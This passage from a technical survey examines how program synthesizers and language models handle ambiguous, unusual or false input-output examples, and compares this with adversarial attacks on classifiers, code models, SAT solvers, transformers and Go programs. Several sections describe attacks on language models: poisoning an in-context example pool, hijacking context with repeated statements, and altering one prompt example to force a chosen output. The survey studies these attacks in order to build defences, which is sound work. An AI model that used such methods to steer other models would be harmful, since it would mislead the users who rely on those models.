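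Chan and Cotterell compare accuracy with and without well-chosen questions, using the same model. Their system starts with 64 sampled programs and samples more when the answers leave only a few. It stops when a single behaviour has more than half the total probability. With their largest model and one starting example, accuracy was 34.2% with questions and 22.4% when a similar number of programs were sampled without questions. Compared with letting the models choose their own questions, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 points for five of the six models and lowered it for the sixth.

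### True and false answers

None of these experiments started with examples an adversary had chosen, but questions should repair the specification just as well in that case if the examples are true and the user answers truthfully. No matter how many two-word names an adversary supplies, one question about a three-word name settles which space the user means. Partition voting can't settle this because it has only the rows it was given.

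Querying the user works particularly well in spreadsheets because the column already contains the inputs that matter. The synthesizer can run every program consistent with the examples on every row, then query the user about a row where the outputs differ. If the outputs agree on every row, the choice of program doesn't affect that column.

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If the target's behaviour starts with probability p of at most one half, and every answer is certain to provide at least γ bits of information, the system stops after at most

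⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. For p = 1/64 and one bit per answer, that is six. The system can still stop at a wrong program, but only if that program's behaviour started out more probable than the target's and fits every answer. Ruling out every rival can take more questions, since the teaching dimension still applies.

False answers are especially harmful when the questions are efficient. In the four-program example, the answer "Jean-Claude" leaves only the target, but that row is the only one separating the target from the last-space program. If an adversary changes the answer to "Jean-Claude Van", the synthesizer returns the last-space program and stops querying. To withstand k false answers, the system needs 2k + 1 separating rows, so it would have to keep querying after only one candidate remained and choose the program with the fewest mismatches.

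The same early stopping can leave a false row in the original specification undetected. If an adversary has already changed "Mary Ann Evans → Mary" to "Mary Ann", only the last-space program fits, so the system asks no questions. Asking about John Stuart Mill would produce the true answer, "John", and expose the contradiction. An adversary who controls every answer can still avoid detection by giving answers that all fit a different program, as the owner of a black box could.

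### When the candidates are all wrong

Questions can only separate programs the search has already found. When Chan and Cotterell's system started from one example, 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fit all the answers. Another 34% to 63% stopped at a wrong program. The system almost never ran out of questions. Runs that returned a program used fewer than three of the 30 permitted examples on average, because the models were overconfident and a wrong behaviour often passed the 50% threshold early.

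Choosing questions for the user at random instead of by expected information changed accuracy by only a few points, though it required about one extra example per run. Sampling more programs improved accuracy more, and accuracy was still rising at 256 samples, the largest number tested.

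## Language models given misleading or unusual examples

Whether a language model finds the right program depends on the probability it assigns to that program given the examples. Strange or false examples can lower that probability even when they make clear what the user wants. But a model can also give a wrong answer because the examples support a different program, and some published tests do not distinguish these two causes of error.

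### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar problems

In 2024, Li and Ellis tested their fine-tuned models in three domains: functions on lists of numbers, text editing, and LOGO, a language whose programs draw by moving a pen. The models sample many programs and discard those that contradict an example.

The models did well on familiar kinds of problem. A model with 33 billion parameters solved 82% of the hard text-editing tasks in a set called PROSE, where FlashFill solved 33%. The training data imitated a small seed set of problems, and results depended on which seeds were used. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of other PROSE problems when the seeds were 40 PROSE problems, but only 59% when they were easier tasks from the SyGuS competition. The two versions of the model differed only in their training data, so by the earlier test most of the 17-point loss is brittleness. However, the seed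 sets differ in both their programs and their inputs, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

Unfamiliar problems became harder for the model, but not impossible. If each sample is correct with probability q, the chance of at least one correct program in K samples is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With 1,000 samples, success is almost certain when q is 1/100 but only about 10% likely when q is 1/10,000.

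Li and Ellis also compared three predictors of how many samples a problem needs: the length of the correct program, its improbability under the training distribution, and its improbability under the model's distribution given the examples, −log q(p | S). The third was the best predictor, which rules out the possibility that the model outputs whatever was common in training regardless of the examples. Otherwise the result is nearly true by definition, since a program with probability 1/500 takes 500 samples on average to appear. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the model gives the correct program a high probability on some problems and not on others.

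An attacker could use the same measure, since anyone with a copy of the model can calculate q(p\* | S) for a target program p\* without drawing any samples. The attacker could then look for true examples that eliminate the rival programs but make this probability as small as possible. Attacking single specifications this way would take little compute, but it would be only approximate, because the model can also succeed by writing the target program differently.

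To reduce the loss on unfamiliar problems, Li and Ellis adapted the model to them:

1. Fine-tune the model on data generated from the seed set.
2. Run it on problems of the new kind, which come with examples but no programs.
3. Add the programs that solve them to the seed set, and return to step 1.

This method raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points or more in all three domains, and roughly tripled the number of long LOGO programs that a model first trained on short ones could write. It did not help with LOGO problems unlike any the model could already solve, although a model trained on long programs solved those too. The method relies on someone to confirm that a program is correct. If a user approves a rival program because it fits everything they check, that program becomes training data for the next round.

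Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* that training on random problems can work better than training on realistic ones. Their programs are sound changes, rules that turn the words of an ancestral language into those of a descendant. They fine-tuned copies of one model on 2,500 synthetic problems each and tested them on real sound changes. Training on random rules with invented but pronounceable words gave an average pass rate of 59.1%. Training on real sound changes from a database, with real ancestral words, gave 39.1% or 50.5%, depending on the ancestral language. Naik and colleagues suspect that the real rules were too uniform, which would fit the earlier evidence in favour of varied training data.

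### How newer models do

No frontier model of late 2026 appears to have a published score on the PROSE tasks. The closest substitute is a benchmark by Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025), *PBEBench*, in which each program is a sequence of find-and-replace steps, such as "replace c with wa", applied to random strings. Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *ReaComp*, later gave one of the models 32 attempts per problem. The table shows results for sequences of two to five steps, with five examples each:

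| Model | Attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 18.5% |
| o3-mini | 1 | 19.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32 | 93.8% |

On a harder set with up to 20 steps and 50 examples per problem, gpt-oss-120b solved 68.4% with 32 attempts. In *ReaComp*, coding agents studied about 100 records of the model's attempts and used them to write conventional search programs. Seven of these programs together solved 84.7% of the harder set without calling a language model. Most of them also worked without modification on real sound changes, which is some evidence that they had not merely adapted to the benchmark's random strings.

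All these scores count any program that fits the given examples, so they do not measure how often the model finds the intended program. On the short sequences, the fitting programs that gpt-oss-120b found in 32 attempts contained about two more letters on average than the originals, so many were probably different programs, although some of these may behave identically to the originals.

### True examples that suggest the wrong rule

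Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, tested GPT-4o on spreadsheet and table tasks. It scored about 80% with partial credit, compared with 57% for the better of two conventional synthesizers. One failure shows how a correct example can mislead. The task was to collect amounts from several rows into a single row. The example table had four rows for the same account, each ending in an amount, and the second column happened to contain 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o wrote a program that used those numbers as positions, and the program crashed on a table where the column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

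Both the intended program and GPT-4o's program fit the example, so this is ambiguity rather than clear brittleness. Starting the example at any other row number would have ruled out GPT-4o's program. An adversary restricted to true examples could instead create ambiguity by selecting rows that happen to be numbered consecutively.

Another failure looks similar but may be easier to fix. GPT-4o's program for extracting the year of an author's death turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065 instead of 1965. Zhang and Park attribute this to a lack of common sense. But the example had included "6-Nov-62 → 1962", and a program that turns 65 into 2065 is unlikely to turn 62 into 1962, so running it on its own example would probably have exposed the error.

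### One altered row that leaves no contradiction

Si and Zhang tested language models on 20 text-editing tasks with a margin of 1. Each model received a clean prompt and, in a separate conversation, the same prompt with one output altered. The models predicted the output for a new input and did not write programs. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were correct for most of the models tested:

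| Model | Clean prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, second configuration | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 15 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0 |

The strongest models look the most fragile partly because, at margin 1, a single altered output is enough to make the rival fit every example. If "Mary Ann Evans → Mary" becomes "Mary Ann", a model that answers "Edgar Allan" for "Edgar Allan Poe" has drawn the best conclusion from its examples but gets no credit.

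If Si and Zhang had scored the answers against the rival program, the strongest models might have got 20 out of 20, but the published scores don't show how many of the wrong answers matched the rival's output. Still, a drop from 20 to 0 fits models that follow the examples consistently, since confused models would probably get a few answers right by accident. The smallest Qwen model started with only ten correct answers and lost five, perhaps because it follows the examples less closely.

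Si and Zhang's symbolic synthesizer failed on its own margin-1 tasks in the same way. The drop therefore reflects a fragile specification much more than a fragile model, and a better model would not prevent it. Si and Zhang rightly describe the test as a check on the scope of their findings, not a broad benchmark, but it does show that an adversary who controls the one decisive example in a prompt can determine the answers of the strongest models tested.

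Models received no credit for giving a warning, but crediting warnings would not have changed much. The altered examples do not contradict each other, so a model could at most have pointed out that only one row shows which of two plausible rules fits.

### A few false rows among ten

A test with false examples reveals a weakness in the model only if the correct examples still outweigh the false ones. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on models from 2024 and early 2025. Each prompt contained ten examples and a warning that some might be wrong. The model had to write a Python function that was correct on ten further inputs.

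In one group of tasks, the hidden rule was addition in base 7, 8 or 9, and the false examples were ordinary decimal sums. In base 8, 36 + 25 = 63, because 6 + 5 is one eight plus three, but a false example would give 61. Unlike random noise, the false examples exactly match the output of a rival program, decimal addition. Every sum involved carrying, so the two programs disagree on all ten examples. The margin is therefore 10, and one false example leaves nine that support the target.

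The table shows DeepSeek-V3's accuracy when it reasons step by step before answering and when it uses sample-steered rule refinement, Li and colleagues' own method.

| Base | Step by step, all true | Step by step, one false | Refinement, all true | Refinement, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.5% | 77.5% | 97% | 96% |
| 8 | 96% | 83% | 99% | 95% |
| 9 | 81.5% | 67.5% | 94% | 94% |

With about 100 tasks per base, the 6-point drop could be chance, but the drops of 13 and 14 points probably aren't. The nine correct rows out of ten are enough to identify the target, and the same model can find it with the refinement method. The model's failures therefore count as brittleness by the earlier test, and they are much better evidence of a weakness in the model than the larger drops in Si and Zhang's experiment.

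The refinement method has the model write several programs, one based on all ten examples and the others on random subsets, some of which may leave out the false example. It runs every program on all ten examples and keeps the one with the fewest mismatches. It then shows the model some of the examples this program gets wrong and asks for a revision, which it accepts only if the new program fits more examples. The method uses many more calls to the model, which may account for part of its higher accuracy.

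The other tasks used random errors. One set had 250 functions on lists of numbers. Another used the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so that a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". The table shows accuracy when the models had to write the function immediately, without reasoning first:

| Model and task | No false rows | One in ten | Two in ten | Three in ten |
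|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o, Caesar cipher | 68.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar cipher | 50.0% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 was also clearly brittle on the Caesar cipher. One correct word is enough to determine the shift, seven words were still correct at the highest noise level, and a program could try all 25 shifts. The list results are harder to interpret because each false row replaced a true one, which also left the models with less information. Some of the drop might have occurred with seven true rows and no false ones.

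### Do the same tasks stay solved?

Average accuracy can hide changes on individual tasks, so Li and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, the share of tasks with the same result (solved or unsolved) with and without false rows. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with one false row in ten:

| Task | Solved both times | Failed both times | Solved only without the false row | Solved only with it | Consistency |
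|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash cipher | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 70% |
| Lists | 165 | 54 | 25 | 6 | 87.6% |

Accuracy on the Atbash cipher was 65% with and without the false row, although the result changed on 30 of the 100 tasks. Li and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability under noise. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and they do not report how often results changed between two runs on identical clean examples, so the false row may not have caused any of the 30 changes. The list results are better evidence that it had an effect, because random variation alone should produce about as many gains as losses and would be very unlikely to produce 6 gains and 25 losses.

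The Atbash results also bear on unusual true examples. This cipher always swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, so all 100 tasks have the same target program and differ only in the words shown. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of them when every example was true. Li and colleagues found that in failed cases it still mistook the cipher for a shift of the alphabet. Either some words make the rule harder to recognize, or the outcome was partly luck. Running each prompt several times would show which. If some sets of words failed consistently, they could be paired with sets that succeeded to give the matched pairs of true specifications that the literature on learned synthesizers lacks.

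### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would keep the target fixed and vary the examples in several ways. Suppose again that the target returns the text before the first space and the rival returns the text before the last one:

| Examples | Best answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, three of which separate the programs | First space | The task is too hard for the model |
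| Strange but true names, three of which separate the programs | First space | Unfamiliar inputs confuse the model |
| Three separating names, one with the rival's output | First space, with a warning about that name | The model does not weigh the examples properly |
| Only the two true separating names from the previous row | First space | The model needed more information |
| One separating name, with the rival's output | Last space | The model does not follow its examples |

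The last row repeats Si and Zhang's test but counts the rival as the right answer. The fourth row adds the control that the list experiment lacked. For the strange names, a symbolic search should first confirm that the examples lead to the target program.

The model should write a program as well as predict outputs, so that anyone can check the program against the examples. It should also have alternatives to answering. One prompt in Chan and Cotterell's study lets a model either request more outputs or commit to a program, with the instruction to commit only if it is highly certain. A third option could let the model flag a row as false. Prompts without false rows would have to offer the same options, since otherwise a model that flags a row every time would get a perfect score for detecting false rows.

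Repeated sampling, the simple attack on single specifications suggested earlier, could be used to choose the strange names adversarially. With a language model, some of the failures it finds would be due to chance, because the search selects the worst of many random answers. Each selected set therefore needs fresh runs, and only failures that recur should count.

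## Comparison with adversarial attacks on other systems

Researchers have studied attacks on other learned systems in much more depth than attacks on program synthesizers. How far their results apply to synthesizers depends on what the adversary may change, what ensures that the right answer stays the same after the change, whether anyone can detect a wrong answer, and which defences have held up. The table covers the first three of these factors.

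| System | What the adversary may change | What keeps the right answer the same | What can reveal a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Pixel values, slightly | The change is too small to matter to a person | Someone looks at the picture |
| Model of code | Variable names, unused code | The program behaves as before | Depends on the task |
| Synthesizer working from English | The wording | The meaning is the same | Test cases |
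| Learned solver | Parts of a formula or map | A mathematical proof | Trying out the solution, if the solver gives one |
| Transformer given examples | Some of the examples | The other examples still determine the rule | Usually nothing |
| Go program | The opponent's moves | The rules of the game | The program loses |
| Synthesizer with a truthful specification | The example inputs | The target supplies the outputs, and every rival still gets an example wrong | Running the program on the examples, if it contradicts one |

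### Small changes to images and code

An attack on an image classifier adjusts the pixels so that the classifier mislabels the picture, but keeps each adjustment so small that a person would hardly notice. The attacker usually finds the adjustments by following the gradient, as in training, but changes the picture instead of the network's weights. The main defence, adversarial training, makes such attacks part of the training. It looks for the weights w that minimize

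average over (x, y) of max_{z in U(x)} L(w, z, y)

where x is a training image, y is its label, U(x) is the set of permitted alterations and L is the loss. The network trains on the worst version of each image that the attack can find, always with the original label.

This defence helps but leaves many errors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifiers got nearly every unaltered picture right. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with further scaling, and estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. So even for images, limiting the size of a change doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same.

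Attackers of models that read source code can make edits that provably preserve a program's behaviour, which is a firmer guarantee than attackers of program synthesizers have. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked a network that suggests names for Java methods. For a method that sorts numbers, the network suggested "sort" with 98.54% confidence. After they renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", it suggested "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Among methods that the network had named correctly, their attack produced a wrong name 94% of the time by renaming one variable. Choosing the new variable names at random, with the same number of tries, did so about two-thirds of the time.

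Yefet and colleagues stopped these attacks completely by training the network without variable names, but its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 100 to 90 on the same methods. Masking variable names that looked out of place lowered the score by only two points, and about three-quarters of the predictions then withstood renaming.

Adversarial training also works for code. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) used the formula above, defining U(x) as the set of programs that an adversary can make from x with up to k behaviour-preserving edits. On one set of Java methods, their attack lowered an ordinary model's F1 score by 32 points and an adversarially trained model's by 4. Training against single edits also protected the models against longer sequences of edits.

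Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found smaller gains from adversarial training on a different task, predicting whether each expression in a JavaScript program is a number, a string or something else. Their edits only had to preserve these types, so an edit could replace 2 with 7 even though that changes what the program does. One network was 86.7% accurate, but it stayed correct under every edit they tried in only 52.1% of cases. Adversarial training raised this to 57.9%.

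Letting the model abstain and removing the parts of the program that were irrelevant to each prediction worked much better. One set of models trained this way answered only about 29% of cases, but with 99.9% accuracy, and adversarial edits almost never led to a wrong answer.

### Rewording an English description

Some synthesizers work from an English description, sometimes with examples. Mrinal Anand, Pratik Kayal and Mayank Singh attacked three of them in *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*. They used AlgoLisp, a collection of artificial problems such as finding the length of a given string. The attacks did not change the ten input-output pairs that come with each problem for testing the returned program.

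SketchAdapt, one of the three systems, uses examples as well as the description. Its network outlines the program, and a symbolic search fills in the gaps. The other two are transformers that read only the description. On unaltered descriptions, all three had error rates of 3% to 4%. The table shows their error rates after each kind of change.

| Change to the description | Right program | SketchAdapt | Plain transformer | Modified transformer |
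|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove redundant words | Same | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 5.7% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Turn active sentences into passive ones | Same | 70.2% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Rename a variable | Uses the new name | 48.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Swap two variables | Uses them the other way round | 70.0% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

Removing words did almost no harm. Putting sentences in the passive voice often made SketchAdapt return a different program when it should have returned the same one. Swapping variables changed the correct program, but the systems often returned the same program as before.

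As a defence, Anand, Kayal and Singh nearly doubled the training data by adding descriptions that they had randomly edited or translated into German and back. SketchAdapt's error rate fell from 70.2% to 19.6% on passive sentences, but only from 70.0% to 67.9% on swapped variables. The new descriptions were paired with the original programs, so they could train a model to ignore differences in wording but not to produce a different program when the meaning changes.

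### Solvers for logic and routing problems

In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked learned solvers for two classic problems. They used only edits whose effect on the answer they could prove in advance, so they did not have to judge whether an edit was harmless. Their method is the closest parallel to attacking a synthesizer with truthful examples.

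One of the problems is satisfiability (SAT). A formula consists of clauses, each of which is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Take

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three clauses. An adversary who knows this solution can add and delete terms freely, as long as each clause keeps at least one term that the solution makes true. Deleting b from the first clause gives

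(a) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

The known solution still works, so the adversary knows that the answer is still yes without solving the new formula. But the edit has removed the only other solution, in which b is true and a and c are false. Deleting a from the first clause instead would break the rule, because the known solution makes b false. The resulting formula would also have a solution, but the adversary would have to search to find that out.

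If a formula has no solution, deleting terms can't create one as long as every clause keeps at least one term, because each deletion leaves fewer ways to make a clause true. Adding clauses can't create a solution either, since the original clauses still contradict each other.

Geisler and colleagues used these rules against NeuroSAT, a network that reads a formula as a graph and answers yes or no. Their attack treats the presence of each term in each clause as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient to the most damaging values, and then samples actual edits from them. NeuroSAT had trained on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. On formulas that have a solution, the attack could change up to 5% of the terms:

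| Edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| One random set of edits | 74% |
| One gradient step | 26% |
| Full attack | Below 20% |

Changing about one term in 500 brought NeuroSAT's accuracy on formulas with a solution below 50%. Formulas without a solution were harder to attack, and deleting terms from them led to wrong answers in about 30% of cases. Over both kinds of formula, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 50.0%.

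Geisler and colleagues ran two conventional solvers on formulas with 50 to 100 variables before and after the attack's edits. Both still took a fraction of a millisecond on average, and on formulas without a solution they were faster after the edits. The attack therefore did not simply find harder problems, and NeuroSAT is brittle by the test applied earlier to synthesizers. In one case, its confidence that a solution existed fell from 100% to 0.59% on a formula with only four variables, for which trying all 16 combinations would have given the answer.

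The other problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An adversary who knows the shortest trip can add a city Z between two neighbouring stops, P and Q, if the detour

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

is shorter than the detour between any other two cities. The shortest new trip is then the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. To see why, suppose that the shortest new trip visited Z between two other cities, R and S. Without Z, it would be a trip through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best. The new trip would therefore be at least as long as the old best plus the detour between R and S, and inserting Z between P and Q would have been shorter.

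One network decides whether a route within a given length exists. In most cases where such a route did exist, adding five cities caused it to answer incorrectly. Another network, which plans the route itself, produced routes more than 2% longer than the shortest. A simple heuristic does about as well on ordinary maps.

Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds with some of the formulas altered. Accuracy under attack rose only from 50.0% to 54.0%, and accuracy on ordinary formulas rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. Training on 10% more ordinary formulas produced neither gain. Every altered formula has a definite right answer, so in principle a solver could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But the remaining errors show that adversarial training can leave a system very vulnerable to attack even when all its training labels are correct.

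NeuroSAT answers only yes or no to whether a formula is satisfiable, and nobody can check that answer without solving the formula. If it gave values for the variables, anyone could check them by substitution. Checking a synthesized program against its examples is a weaker test, because the program can fit them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

### The same kind of attack on a specification

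A comparable attack on a synthesizer would start from a target program and a truthful specification. The adversary would change example inputs and run the target to get the new outputs. The target would then always fit the examples, but a rival program might fit them too. The adversary therefore also needs a rule, like the one about clauses, that every rival program must still get at least one example wrong.

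Suppose the language contains only the four name programs from the beginning of this report, and the user wants the text before the first space. The examples "Mary Ann Evans → Mary" and "Jean-Luc Picard → Jean-Luc" together rule out the other three programs. If the adversary keeps these two examples, it can add any others with their true outputs, such as "x9--Q 7 7 → x9--Q", without changing which program is correct.

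The same reasoning works in larger languages, because adding true examples can shrink the version space but never removes the target. Let S be the set of examples that the adversary keeps and X any set of additional true examples. If a fixed ranking puts the target first among the programs in V(S), it also puts the target first in V(S ∪ X). A symbolic synthesizer therefore needs to confirm only once, for S, that the target ranks first. The adversary can then try as many sets X as it likes by running only the target program and the synthesizer under attack. For a model that expects five examples, the adversary could keep two and vary the other three. If the model succeeds when those three are ordinary and fails when they are unusual, ambiguity can't be the reason for the failure.

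Finding the worst example inputs would be harder than finding the worst edits to a formula, because changing an input also changes its output and there is usually no gradient through the target program. An adversary could hold the outputs fixed while it takes a gradient step, round the inputs to valid values, and rerun the program to get new outputs before the next step. Trying inputs at random is simpler but may take much longer. On satisfiable formulas, Geisler and colleagues needed about 9,500 random sets of edits on average to do as much damage as their gradient attack.

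### Examples in a prompt

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that do linear regression from examples in their prompt. This task resembles program induction, with linear functions as the hidden programs. The paper proves that, for a transformer with one simplified layer, an adversary can force any prediction by changing a single example.

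With only one input number, and the trained weight set to 1 for simplicity, this transformer's prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = x · (x₁y₁ + … + x_M y_M) / M

Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the examples are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). In each example, the product of input and output is 2, so the average is 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct. An adversary who wants a prediction of 30 needs an average of 10, or a total of 40. The last three examples contribute 6, so the first must contribute 34. The adversary can change the first example's output, making it (1, 34), or its input, making it (17, 2).

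Ordinary least squares would also predict 30 from the examples that include (1, 34). A method that minimizes the number of mismatches would not, because y = 2x still fits three of the four examples.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked standard transformers, which received 40 examples with 20 input numbers each. Changing the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target, while attacks that changed only outputs generally had to change several.

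These failures are not due to ambiguity. With randomly drawn inputs, a rival linear rule can agree with the true one on at most 19 of the 40 examples, so the two disagree on at least 21. Choosing the rule with the fewest mismatches would therefore recover the true one even after up to ten examples were changed. The rule is also not hard to find. If seven examples are false, a random choice of 20 avoids them all about once in 240 tries. Those 20 determine the rule, and comparing it with the other examples shows whether the 20 were all true.

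Adversarial training worked better here than it did for NeuroSAT. Training against attacks that changed three examples gave considerable protection against attacks that changed seven, and adding the attacks only in the last sixth of training worked about as well as using them throughout. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately when the training attacks changed outputs and hardly fell when they changed inputs. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task. They also found that attacks on one large transformer often failed to steer another with the same design but different random starting weights.

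True examples can mislead a transformer as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked versions of GPT-2 to name Rafael Nadal's best sport. All answered "tennis". The smallest switched to "basketball" after reading twice that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, and a version with three times as many layers did so after reading it 11 times. The statement is true and is not evidence against tennis, so the wrong answers show a weakness in the models.

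Their mathematical analysis covers a simpler case, in which a transformer sorts points into two classes. The adversary repeats one correctly labeled example that lies very close to the new point but just across the boundary. Deeper transformers, and those trained on longer lists of examples, withstood more repetitions. However, one repeated example gives little information about where the boundary is, so a transformer can withstand the attack only by relying on what it learned in training. The result is therefore less relevant to a synthesizer whose examples identify the target.

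An attacker may not need access to the target model. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can edit a collection from which someone else will draw examples. The attack uses an openly available model to find small changes to the example texts, such as swapping in synonyms or altering single characters, and leaves the labels unchanged. These changes lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 10%.

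### Go programs

Attacks on strong Go programs show that a system's average performance can reveal little about its worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponents did not play Go especially well, but they won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, such as letting them capture a large ring of its stones.

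The rules of Go determine who has won, so ambiguity cannot explain KataGo's losses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

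### Which lessons apply to program synthesis

The strongest lesson from attacks on other systems is that robustness tests should search for the worst case. Random edits hardly affected NeuroSAT, but one gradient step made it fail on most formulas that had a solution. A synthesizer that handles randomly chosen unusual inputs could have the same weakness. The search has to target the synthesizer under test and be repeated after each repair, since defended Go programs lost to new opponents. Reusing examples that made another model fail is a weaker test, because attacks may not transfer even between transformers of the same design.

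Guarantees can also carry over to program synthesizers if they are based on the number of changed examples rather than the size of each change, as in partition voting. Bielik and Vechev suggest another kind of guarantee, which comes from checking every permitted edit to a program. This may be possible once a prediction depends on only a few parts of the program, and the same approach could work for a synthesizer with a small language and short inputs. Abstaining is also more attractive in programming by example than in most of these other settings, because the user can often resolve the doubt with one more example.

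Adversarial training for images gives every altered version of x the original answer y, on the assumption that small changes do not affect the correct answer. That assumption is unsafe in program synthesis, because changing "Mary" to "Mary Ann" in a specification can change which program is correct. A synthesizer trained to return the original program anyway would learn to ignore the examples that determine the correct program, much as the AlgoLisp systems ignored swapped variables.

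Attacks used to train a synthesizer should therefore either keep the examples true and sufficient to rule out every rival program, or, for each rival, falsify fewer than half of the examples that separate it from the target. Suh and Timen's retraining keeps every output true but does not check whether the examples rule out rivals.

Large changes to the examples can leave the correct program the same. Shin and colleagues replaced every grid in the Karel test set but kept the target programs, and a network trained on varied grids still found most of those programs.
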